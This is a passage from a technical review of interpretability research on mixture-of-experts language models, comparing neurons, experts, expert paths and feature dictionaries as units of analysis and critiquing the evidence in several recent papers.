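Part of this result follows from the definition, because the researchers used the same neurons to pick the experts and to measure what those experts held. Routing on the other half of the documents is a better check. There, enriched experts received a larger share of the routing for their own kind of text than for other kinds, by 14 to 26 percentage points in five models but only 4 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

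The results so far are fairly encouraging for studying whole experts, but which neurons are active inside an expert gives a reason to study individual neurons. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two halves of the same kind of text shared 66% of their selected neurons. They would have shared 38% if each expert had supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random from its own pool. The overlap expected by chance was 6.25%, so the number of neurons each expert supplies accounts for about half of the agreement above chance, and which neurons they are accounts for the rest. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the number each expert supplies accounts for only about a fifth.

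The same expert also uses different neurons for different kinds of text. If an expert's neurons kept the same order of importance for every kind of text, different kinds would share 29% of their selected neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 40% in OLMoE. The measured overlaps were 16% and 24%. Sampling noise lowers these figures somewhat, but two halves of the same kind of text are subject to the same noise and overlap far more.

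Describing an expert as a single unit would miss these differences. An expert that is important for both medicine and code might perform one function with two sets of neurons, or two largely unrelated functions. The importance score can't distinguish these cases because it measures the size of a neuron's output but not its direction.

### Changes during training

The researchers also followed neurons through training, using 34 saved versions of OLMoE and seven of OpenMoE. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance and correlated the rankings from successive versions. They did the same for experts, measuring each expert's importance as the sum of its neurons' scores.

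| Typical rank correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one saved version to the next | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Experts, one saved version to the next | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, first version to last | 0.337 | 0.450 |
| Experts, first version to last | 0.433 | 0.526 |

The first two rows are medians and the last two are averages. Experts look much more stable than neurons from one version to the next, and the researchers conclude that neurons keep reorganizing inside experts whose importance has apparently settled. But the last two rows show that expert rankings also change greatly over the whole run, because their smaller changes add up.

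Some of the extra stability is also expected from adding up about a thousand numbers. If half the neurons in an expert become more important and half become less important, the total barely moves. The changes inside the expert can still be real. In OLMoE, the neurons that changed most between versions changed in the same direction on new text in 89% of cases. There were also many stretches of training in which the neuron ranking changed noticeably while at most 5% of the routing moved between experts.

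Later training changes the neurons much less. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example answers and then on human or automated preferences. In OLMoE, the median neuron correlation was 0.97 across the first step and above 0.99 afterwards. In Instella, another open MoE model, it was 0.85 and then also above 0.99. A description of an expert made at the end of pre-training may therefore remain valid after preference training, but one made early in pre-training probably won't.

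### Pruning as a practical test

If neurons are a better unit than experts, removing unimportant neurons should do less damage than removing unimportant experts. A pruning method based on the neuron score removes the lowest-scoring neurons in each layer, whichever expert they belong to. One version adds up each neuron's scores over all kinds of text. Another puts the scores for different kinds of text on the same scale, then uses each neuron's highest score, so that it keeps neurons that matter for only one kind. With a quarter of the routed neurons removed, the six models kept about 90–98% of their original performance. Removing half saved 36–43% of the memory, but performance varied widely, with the first version keeping 61–88%.

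The comparison with REAP, a method that removes whole experts, covers only two models and gives mixed results. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with three-quarters of the network's routed part kept, the better neuron method averaged 71.9 on 11 tests and REAP averaged 69.0 (the original model scored 74.7). On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with half kept, REAP averaged 60.8 and the better neuron method averaged 52.7.

The text used to calculate importance can matter more than the choice of unit. When the researchers pruned half of Qwen3-30B-A3B using 11 kinds of text, its score on one programming test fell from 88 to 4. When they used only the five kinds of free text, it fell to 67. They compared their method with published versions of REAP, which had used its own choice of text, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether neurons or experts are the better unit.

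### Key neurons and the role of shared experts

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 13 MoE models as they answered test questions. They scored each neuron with a form of direct logit attribution, applied to the token the model wrote. They called a neuron "key" for a question if it scored in the top 0.1% of its layer for any token of the answer, and an expert "key" for a task if it contained a key neuron for at least 60% of the task's questions.

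On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, 31% of the experts in gpt-oss-20b were key, compared with 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3% in Qwen3-Next. Ying and colleagues interpret a high share as collaboration among experts and suggest that it is associated with stronger general ability. But the share also depends on how many experts a model has and how large they are. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 large experts, while a layer of Qwen3-Next has more than 500 small ones, so an expert in gpt-oss-20b is much more likely to contain at least one key neuron. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are safest within one family of models.

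They also measured the share of all neurons that were key for at least one question, and argue that stronger models need fewer. On GSM8K, this share was 1.6% in gpt-oss-20b and 7.2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the difference depends heavily on the scoring method. When they scored neurons by activation instead of by effect on the output, the shares were 4.7% and 5.6%.

Their most useful finding for choosing a unit of analysis is that, in the models with shared experts, the ten experts most often involved in answering MMLU questions were all shared. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3.3% of experts were key for all three of school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and 91% of those were shared experts. In Qwen3-Next, shared experts made up 49% of the experts that were key for all three, even though only one of the 513 experts in each layer is shared.

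This is partly because a shared expert can contribute to every token, while a routed expert can contribute only when the router selects it. Still, it exposes a gap in the neuron rankings of *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, which leave out shared experts. Four of the paper's six models have shared experts, so the rankings may omit some neurons that matter for every kind of text.

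Ying and colleagues conclude that experts are difficult to treat as independent units for separate tasks. In models without shared experts, they attribute this to load balancing, which keeps any expert from taking over a task. They didn't train models with and without load balancing to test that explanation.

### Experts or neurons?

The argument that clean neurons justify interpreting whole experts is weak at both steps. The probing scores may be due in large part to the search and the router's filtering, and even clean neurons wouldn't guarantee a coherent expert. Experts could still be coherent for other reasons, but researchers have to show that by testing descriptions of the experts themselves, as Herbst and colleagues later did.

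The claim that expert boundaries hide the real organization has better support, but it is too strong as a general statement. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert accounts for about half of the agreement between two samples of similar text, and the experts that contain a subject's neurons tend to receive that subject's tokens. The boundaries are therefore far from arbitrary, though the neurons inside an expert do add information.

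The two papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they look for different kinds of organization. Herbst and colleagues think experts perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX. An expert like that would be useful for both mathematics and code, so an analysis by subject would classify it as mixed even if it did only one thing. But finding such an expert wouldn't show that the others in its layer are equally simple.

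A researcher who wants to know where a model handles medical text therefore has good reason to look at neurons as well as experts. Someone searching for narrow operations might reasonably start with experts, since there are far fewer of them. Doubts about the expert as a unit of study could also have kept researchers working on neurons, but these results can't explain the delay before 2025, because the earliest dates from September of that year.

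## Describing an expert in words

If an expert has a coherent role, a short description of that role should predict what the expert does on new text. Two groups tested this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Herbst and colleagues wrote one-sentence labels for about a thousand experts, and most scored well. Lasy and colleagues concluded that one sentence usually isn't enough, because an expert handles several unrelated kinds of text. Both groups studied OLMoE, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement.

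### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues adapted the pipeline that Bills and colleagues had built for neurons. To rank passages, they used their measure of an expert's activity, the routing weight times the length of the output vector, and scored a passage $s$ by its highest value on any token:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert .$$

The rest of the procedure has four steps:

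1. They took one random 32-token passage from each document in the Pile until they had two million tokens, or about 62,500 passages, and kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert.
2. They gave 20 of the 40 to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with the tokens that reached the expert marked. For the strongest tokens, they added the three vocabulary entries that the expert's output most promoted, according to the logit lens. An expert that is active on "New" and promotes "York" and "Jersey" probably completes names.
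3. The language model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.
4. The same language model, now acting as a judge, read the label and 20 new passages. Ten came from the expert's own top 40 and ten from the top passages of other experts in the layer. The label's score is the F1 of the judge's answers.

The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3, the model with the sparsest routing, often scored above 0.9. The experts seemed to have four main kinds of role:

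| Role | Example | Strongest on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building words | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | Further word fragments |
| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
| Subject matter | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Nested LaTeX expressions | Closing brackets |

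Several of the failed labels were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer seems to predict verbs after words such as "can" and "to". A few of its 20 passages involved words like "defeat" and "prevail", so the label described verbs of achievement. The judge then rejected passages with ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" and found only one of the ten positives, so the label scored 0.18.

In another case, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the label described the expert as completing abbreviations. The same expert also continued "j" to "jungle" and "C" to the colon of a file path. It might have one role, continuing very short fragments, or it might have several.

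A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The label for expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9 was "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and it scored 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects recurring letter patterns such as "iy" and "uru". One of its top passages mentions GuruFocus.com, a financial website.

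Vague labels can also score well on this test. If a label fit half of the experts in a layer equally well, the judge would accept all ten positives and about five of the ten negatives, and the label would score 0.80. This may be a real problem in early layers. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 20 of the 64 labels begin with "mid-word" or "sub-word", and many go on to mention proper nouns and technical terms. A score of 0.8 shows that a label narrows down an expert's role, but the same label might fit many other experts in the layer.

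The label and its test also rely on extreme cases. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but the pipeline uses only the 40 passages with the highest peaks.

### Checking labels against predictions

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert promotes the words that its label implies. For ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each test case has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, the word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked the layer's 64 experts by direct logit attribution to the target.

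In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so nearly any selected expert would qualify. The 80% figure is also unremarkable on its own, since the average expert isn't selected for 87.5% of tokens. But the contrast between the two kinds of sentence shows that the labels can predict when the router will select an expert, even on newly written text. The cases in which the expert ranked first are better evidence that it promotes the expected word. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they didn't remove or change any expert, and direct logit attribution doesn't predict what would happen if they did.

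### Broad subjects or narrow tasks?

Based on the labels, Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks and don't specialize in broad subjects such as biology. To check this without the labels, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 groups by clustering the columns of its unembedding matrix. In the 5,000-group version, one group contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

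Let $P$ be the share of an expert's tokens that fall in each group, $Q$ the average of these shares over the layer's experts, and $M$ the midpoint $(P+Q)/2$. The specialization score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$S = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},$$

which is 0 for an expert that matches the layer average and 1 for an expert with no overlap with it. For example, suppose there are only two groups, brackets and everything else, and brackets make up 10% of the layer's average. An expert with 50% brackets scores 0.15, and one with 90% scores 0.53. Herbst and colleagues also subtracted the score that an expert would get from drawing the same number of tokens at random.

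They calculated the score once for the tokens that reach an expert and once for the tokens that its output promotes:

| OLMoE expert | Inputs, 10 groups | Inputs, 5,000 groups | Outputs, 10 groups | Outputs, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter patterns in names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

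The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote a narrow set. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", in text about games, and promotes words such as "raid" and "spell", so counting the tokens it receives would reveal almost nothing about it. Across OLMoE's late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

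This argument has two problems. Dividing groups into smaller ones can raise the Jensen–Shannon divergence but never lower it. The clusterings here aren't exact subdivisions of one another, but the divergence should still rise somewhat with the number of groups. The ten large groups also don't seem to correspond to subjects. The one that Herbst and colleagues show consists of word stems and verbs such as "analys", "synth" and "walked". Subjects such as economics and computing appear among the 1,000 groups, so a specialist in economics could easily score low with ten. The scores show that many late experts promote a narrow vocabulary, but this is compatible with either a narrow task or a narrow subject, and role-playing games are arguably a subject.

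### A list of cases

Lasy and colleagues set out to explain the router's selections. Their method, RouterInterp, starts from SAE features of the residual stream and looks for the ones that make the router choose a given expert. An expert's routing margin is

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is its router score and $\tau_i(x)$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. In the earlier four-expert example, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts selected, expert B has a margin of 1 − 0 = 1 and expert C has a margin of 0 − 1 = −1.

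The method then estimates how much of the margin each active feature $f$ is responsible for:

$$c_{i,f}(x) = z_f(x)\; d_f^{\top}\,\nabla_x m_i(x).$$

A feature's contribution to an expert's margin is the feature's strength $z_f$ times the rate at which the margin grows along the feature's direction $d_f$. If a feature contributes 1.5 to expert B's margin of 1, removing the feature would lower the margin to about −0.5, and the router would no longer select B. Lasy and colleagues average the positive contributions over tokens where the router selects the expert, subtract the same average over all other tokens, and rank the features by the difference. They keep the top 45 for each expert and assign each feature to at most one expert.

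For each feature, they collect passages in which the feature is active, some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. The latter show that the feature alone isn't enough for the router to select the expert. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads all the groups of passages, merges similar groups, and describes the situations that lead to selection.

The description of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists injuries and medical conditions ("bruised", "blister"), the final parts of brand names, electronic components ("diode", "resistor"), and technical writing of many kinds. Another expert combines C and C++ preprocessor directives with herbs and spices. These descriptions are harder to use than a one-line label, and they get longer with more features. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens and raised the average score by only about 0.03. Some of the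 cases are also very broad, such as "technical writing", which includes code, mathematics, science, law and medicine.

Neither group needed unusual resources, which is further evidence that a lack of resources didn't delay the labelling of experts. Lasy and colleagues trained dictionaries for four OLMoE layers in about two hours on a single A100 chip, and used existing public dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b. Each group had to devise a measure that neuron labelling doesn't require, but neither measure is complicated.

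### Why might unrelated inputs share an expert?

Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Related patterns might share an expert, which would make it a specialist in, say, medicine. Or an expert might handle largely unrelated patterns. They call this second possibility the superposed specialization hypothesis and give two arguments for it.

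One argument, based on interference, is that training should favour experts that combine unrelated patterns. In a dense network, two features can share neurons with little interference if they are rarely active together. Anatomy and disease often come up in the same place, so an expert that handled both would often have to keep their signals apart, whereas one that handled anatomy and preprocessor directives would almost never have to. But related inputs may also need similar processing, and an expert that handles them together could use the same neurons for both. The interference argument includes no comparison of this benefit with the harm from interference.

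The other argument is that balancing the load within small batches forces the router to spread each subject over many experts, so each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects. It is unclear how well this applies to OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues note that its training batches contained four million tokens, which would normally cover many subjects. The argument would still apply if training balanced the load within smaller parts of each batch.

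The hypothesis is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that tokens with similar hidden states usually go to the same experts, because an expert can receive several separate groups of similar tokens. For example, if an expert's router vector is (1, 1), the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both get a score of 3, although they are perpendicular.

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 features would fall in one cluster. If the features had nothing in common and the clusters were the same size, they would fall in about $50\,(1-0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$ clusters on average. Each expert's features fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer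 15 of OLMoE.

These results are strong evidence against one subject per expert, at least in the two layers shown. The features are somewhat more alike than a random selection, but how much more is unclear, because unequal clusters would bring the random figure below 16.6. Two choices in the method may also make experts look more mixed than they are. Since each feature can belong to only one expert, two experts that both handle code must split the code features, and less relevant features may fill the remaining places. The count also treats all 20 features equally, even if a few account for most of the selections.

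More importantly, the clusters group features by meaning, so an expert that closes brackets in many kinds of text would count as mixed here too. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts might group inputs by the operation they need, but leave the question to future work.

### Why the scores disagree

Lasy and colleagues also ran Herbst and colleagues' labelling method and scored both sets of descriptions with their own test. For each expert, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged 15 passages containing tokens sent to the expert and 85 passages in which the router never selected it. The table gives average F1 scores:

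| Description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Label from passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, while the same method averages 0.31 here. Much of the difference comes from the mix of passages. If a share $p$ of the passages are positive, a judge that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

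$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With ten positives and ten negatives, this is 0.67. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it is 0.26. The mix also changes the score of a label that contains real information:

| Judge's answers | 10 positive, 10 negative | 15 positive, 85 negative |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| "Yes" to 80% of positives and 20% of negatives | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "Yes" to 80% of positives and 10% of negatives | 0.84 | 0.68 |

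So the same label could score 0.80 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. The remaining gap between 0.55 and 0.31 is still large. Some of it probably comes from stricter judging, because Lasy and colleagues told their judge to reject passages that share only a word or a broad topic with the description.

The two tests also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues describe when an expert writes most strongly, and their positive passages are all extreme cases. Lasy and colleagues describe when the router selects an expert, and their positives include passages where the expert may write very little. A narrow description can do well on the extreme cases and miss the rest. On OLMoE, 19% of the experts scored zero with Herbst and colleagues' method because the descriptions were too narrow.

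But this difference seems to explain only part of RouterInterp's lead. When Lasy and colleagues chose passages by router score, which matches their test more closely, the average on gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.38 to 0.42. Grouping the passages by SAE feature raised it further, to 0.49. The length of the descriptions may also contribute, since a list of cases can cover more passages than a label of at most 12 words.

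RouterInterp's scores are moderate. On gpt-oss-20b, the judge found 64% of the positive passages, and 47% of the passages it accepted were correct. The judge seems reasonable, since in a check on 150 examples, two people agreed with it 86% of the time and with each other 81% of the time.

Both groups could be right about OLMoE. An expert might do one recognizable thing when its output is large and do little on the many other tokens it receives. Then the one-sentence label would describe most of its effect on the model, and the list of cases would describe the router. But if the expert's total output is spread over many kinds of text, the label describes only a small part of what it does. Sampling passages across the whole range of output sizes would show how far down the label still applies. Weaker activations also changed the result in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and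 transcoders.

### A single number for specialization

A description's score depends on the language model that writes the description and the one that judges it. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* partly avoids this by using SAE features to compute a Semantic Specialization Index. The researchers found that specialization didn't rise or fall steadily during training and didn't keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. They suggest an optimal level of specialization exists. If that is right, better models won't necessarily have experts that are easier to describe.

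Any measure of this kind depends on the quality of its dictionary. Lasy and colleagues found that SAE features predicted routing worst in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b (an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.79 in layer 20), which is also where the dictionaries reconstructed activations least accurately. An apparent change in specialization between two stages of training could therefore be partly a change in how well the dictionary fits.

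### Labelling sets and paths of experts

If single experts are too mixed to label, combinations of experts might be easier to label. A token goes to several experts in each layer, so one could label the set of experts it uses in one layer or the path it takes across layers. Lasy and colleagues mention both as possible alternatives.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* argues that the path is the natural unit. The researchers ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b, recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer from 8 to 16, and grouped tokens with identical sequences, or paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. Another contained the brand names Adidas, McDonald and Lenovo (in Chinese), and a third contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. The researchers say that thousands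 of groups were similarly coherent.

Their explanation is that each layer sorts tokens by a different property. The part of a token's vector that the router can read predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. A path therefore combines nine different coarse choices, which together can pick out something quite specific. The part that the router can't read contains much of the same information, though, since it still predicted the current layer's choice about two-thirds of the time.

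Some of this coherence would be expected from any series of filters. If "overseas" and "diode" share an expert in one layer, they are unlikely to share one in all nine, even if no layer sorts by meaning. The researchers clustered tokens in each layer by the readable part of the vector, the unreadable part and the whole vector, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases. But ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 different vocabulary entries for the readable part, compared with 1.1 for the unreadable part and 1.4 for the whole vector. The last two mostly grouped repetitions of the same token.

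This suggests that routing groups different words by shared meaning or function. However, the readable part has at most 32 of the vector's 2,880 dimensions in this model, and any part that small might lose information about exact words. Repeating the test with random 32-dimensional parts of the vector would show how much of the effect is specific to the router.

Other evidence that paths are meaningful is thinner. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the word "bank" went to largely different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Of the experts used for either phrase, 14% were used for both at each of the first two steps and 33% at the third. This is only one word in two phrases. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found paths that mainly process punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. These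 are closer to grammatical categories than to the meanings in gpt-oss-20b's paths. Such paths appeared both in an ordinary MoE model and in one trained to use fewer paths.

Paths and sets also lack the main practical advantage of experts, which is their small number. The nine layers of gpt-oss-20b contain 288 experts but allow about 35 trillion paths, even if we count only the top expert in each layer and ignore the other three that process each token. Sets within one layer are more manageable in that model, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, but OLMoE has 4.4 billion ways to choose eight from 64. Only a small fraction of these combinations will be common, but a researcher who labelled paths would still have thousands of narrow units to describe, much like someone working with a feature dictionary.

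## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs for routed models

A feature dictionary describes the activations at one point in a model. In an MoE layer, it can describe the residual stream, the sum of the experts' outputs, or each expert's output separately, and this choice limits what researchers can learn from it about the experts.

Summing the experts' outputs removes the information about which expert contributed what. Suppose expert A outputs (2, 0) and expert B outputs (0, 1) on one token, while expert C outputs (1, 1) and expert D outputs (1, 0) on another. Both sums are (2, 1), so a dictionary placed after the sum would give both tokens the same features. Placing a dictionary on each expert avoids this, but each dictionary can be trained only on the tokens routed to its expert.

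### Dictionaries placed outside the experts

The easiest option is to train SAEs on the residual stream, as in a dense model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in versions with up to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, compared with 16 for the dense models in the release. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses residual-stream SAEs for one layer each of gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The interpretability company Goodfire published two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first for a model of that size.

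Public dictionaries exist for MoE models, but few of them provide any information about experts. Someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model can often treat it as dense, which may have given researchers less reason to look inside the experts.

Researchers can still compare features with routing afterwards. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, an early version of their study of word meanings. They trained an SAE on the router's input vectors in layer 7 of DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 tokens from the model's attempts at one simulated laboratory task. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and five experts were each among the most used on at least half of the tokens that activated it. Olson and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in kinds of reasoning. But three of the five also often received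 words such as "reactor" and "microscope", so these experts may be heavily used on any text about this task.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, linked features to experts more systematically. They fine-tuned three MoE models to follow user preferences, such as a style or a level of expertise, then compared each model with its original using a crosscoder, an SAE shared by two models. Each feature in a crosscoder has a separate output vector for each model. If the vector is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first. In layer 25 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model.

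The crosscoder reads activations after the layer has summed its experts' outputs, so Islam and colleagues had to infer each feature's expert from the routing. For each feature, they looked for the expert that the router selected more often on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens in the same passages. One feature tracks how much the intended audience knows, and the router sent 52% of the tokens where it was active to expert 101.

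Repeating the matching on random subsets of the passages gave an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1 for the chosen experts. Different features also mostly matched different experts, for a "distinctiveness" of 0.94. This distinctiveness is weak evidence of specialization, because if each feature were matched to one of the 128 experts at random, two features would rarely share an expert and the score would be about 0.99.

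Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the links are correlational. When they raised the router scores of the linked experts in the original model, its predictions moved closer to the fine-tuned model's than when they raised the scores of random experts. This suggests that the linked experts matter for personalization. It doesn't show that each preference has its own experts, because they didn't compare the experts for one preference with those for another.

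Crosscoders can also compare an MoE model with a dense one. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of parameters used per token. With a crosscoder, they found 910 features specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. They conclude that the MoE model learned fewer but more specialized features. However, the MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, while specialized features would be expected to be active less often. They also didn't examine what any of the features meant.

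### One dictionary per expert

*The Router Already Knows* describes dictionaries placed on the experts themselves. The researchers gave each of the 128 routed experts in the 15th of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 30 layers its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, the matching dictionary opens and keeps its four strongest features:

$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i u + b_i)\big).$$

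Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the reconstruction of expert $i$'s output, $W_i$ and $b_i$ determine how strongly each feature is present, and the columns of $D_i$ are the features' directions. In the SAE version, the input $u$ is the expert's output. In the transcoder version, $u$ is the layer's input, so the dictionary has to predict the expert's output. Each token goes to eight experts, so 4,096 of the 65,536 features are available to it, and it uses at most 32.

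The researchers measured the share of variance explained in the experts' weighted outputs:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum g_i^2\,\lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i\rVert^2}{\sum g_i^2\,\lVert y_i - \bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the expert's real output, $g_i$ is its routing weight and $\bar{y}$ is the average output in training. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

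They compared this design with three controls. Two have eight dictionaries, one for each routing rank, so the token's highest-scoring expert always uses the first dictionary, whichever expert it is. The third has 128 dictionaries but reshuffles their assignment to experts for every passage. They trained all four designs on ten million tokens of web text and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Dictionaries | Features in total | Features open per token | SAE | Transcoder |
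|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per expert, 512 features each | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank, 8,192 features each | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, 512 features each | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Reshuffled, 512 features each | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide rank dictionaries have as many features in total as the expert dictionaries, so total feature count can't explain the gain. The narrow rank dictionaries have as few features available per token, so a smaller choice of features can't explain it either. The reshuffled design matches the expert dictionaries on both numbers and also splits its features into 128 dictionaries. Its low scores show that the split helps only when each dictionary stays with the same expert.

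The worst run of the expert dictionaries beat the best run of every control, but two of the controls may be weaker than they look. A wide rank dictionary could learn the same 512 features as the narrow one and leave the rest unused, so with enough training it should do at least as well. In the transcoder test it did worse (0.347 against 0.371), which suggests that it needed more training. The researchers acknowledge that it might improve with longer training or settings tuned for it. The reshuffled transcoder's task is nearly impossible because its dictionaries all receive the same input, which contains no information about which of the eight experts each should predict.

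Part of the gain may also come from geometry. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its output is a weighted sum of 704 fixed vectors and can vary in at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. If an expert had only one neuron, all its outputs would lie on a line, and two features (one for each direction) would reconstruct them perfectly whatever the neuron responded to. A dictionary dedicated to one expert can learn where that expert's outputs lie, while a rank dictionary has to cover the outputs of many experts. The researchers didn't measure how much of the gain this explains.

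The researchers suggest a simple baseline that they haven't run, which keeps the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. It needs no training, and the comparison is important because neurons did well against transcoders in dense models.

They also didn't test whether people can interpret the features, or whether the model would still work if the reconstructions replaced the experts' outputs. Several dictionaries may have learned the same feature. The results cover only one layer and exclude its shared expert. Even in the better version, the features leave 48% of the variance in the experts' outputs unexplained.

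The experiment shows that a first attempt was practical despite the shortage of tokens per expert. Each expert received on average about 625,000 of the ten million training tokens, and the whole training set was one-thirtieth the size of the one Draye and colleagues used for a dense model. Training took 10–16% more chip time than it did for the wide rank dictionaries, even though each token had one-sixteenth as many features to score.

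### Should the features be neurons?

The circuit-tracer library, described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b among those it supports, so researchers can build attribution graphs for at least one MoE model. But a transcoder that replaces a whole MoE layer also replaces its router, so the graph can't show which experts were involved.

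Shabalin and Piotrowski give another reason to avoid these transcoders, based on a test in layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The layer has 131,584 neurons, counting the shared expert. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, almost enough for two per neuron (one for positive values and one for negative). An ideal transcoder could therefore copy nearly all the neurons. The one they trained matched only 25.6% of them, and initializing its features to neuron directions raised this to 44.0%.

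They recommend using at least four times as many features as neurons, and say that in practice this rules out transcoders for MoE models. This model would need about 526,000 features per layer, or 21 million across all 40 layers. By the same standard, the per-expert dictionaries in *The Router Already Knows* are much too narrow, with 512 features for 704 neurons. Their features might be rough copies of the neurons, which is another reason to run the neuron baseline.

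MoE neurons may also be more specific than dense ones. In the two-word phrase test, neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched 20.1% of the phrases, far more than neurons in the dense Gemma 3 4B but far fewer than Gemma 3 4B's transcoder.

### Early attribution graphs

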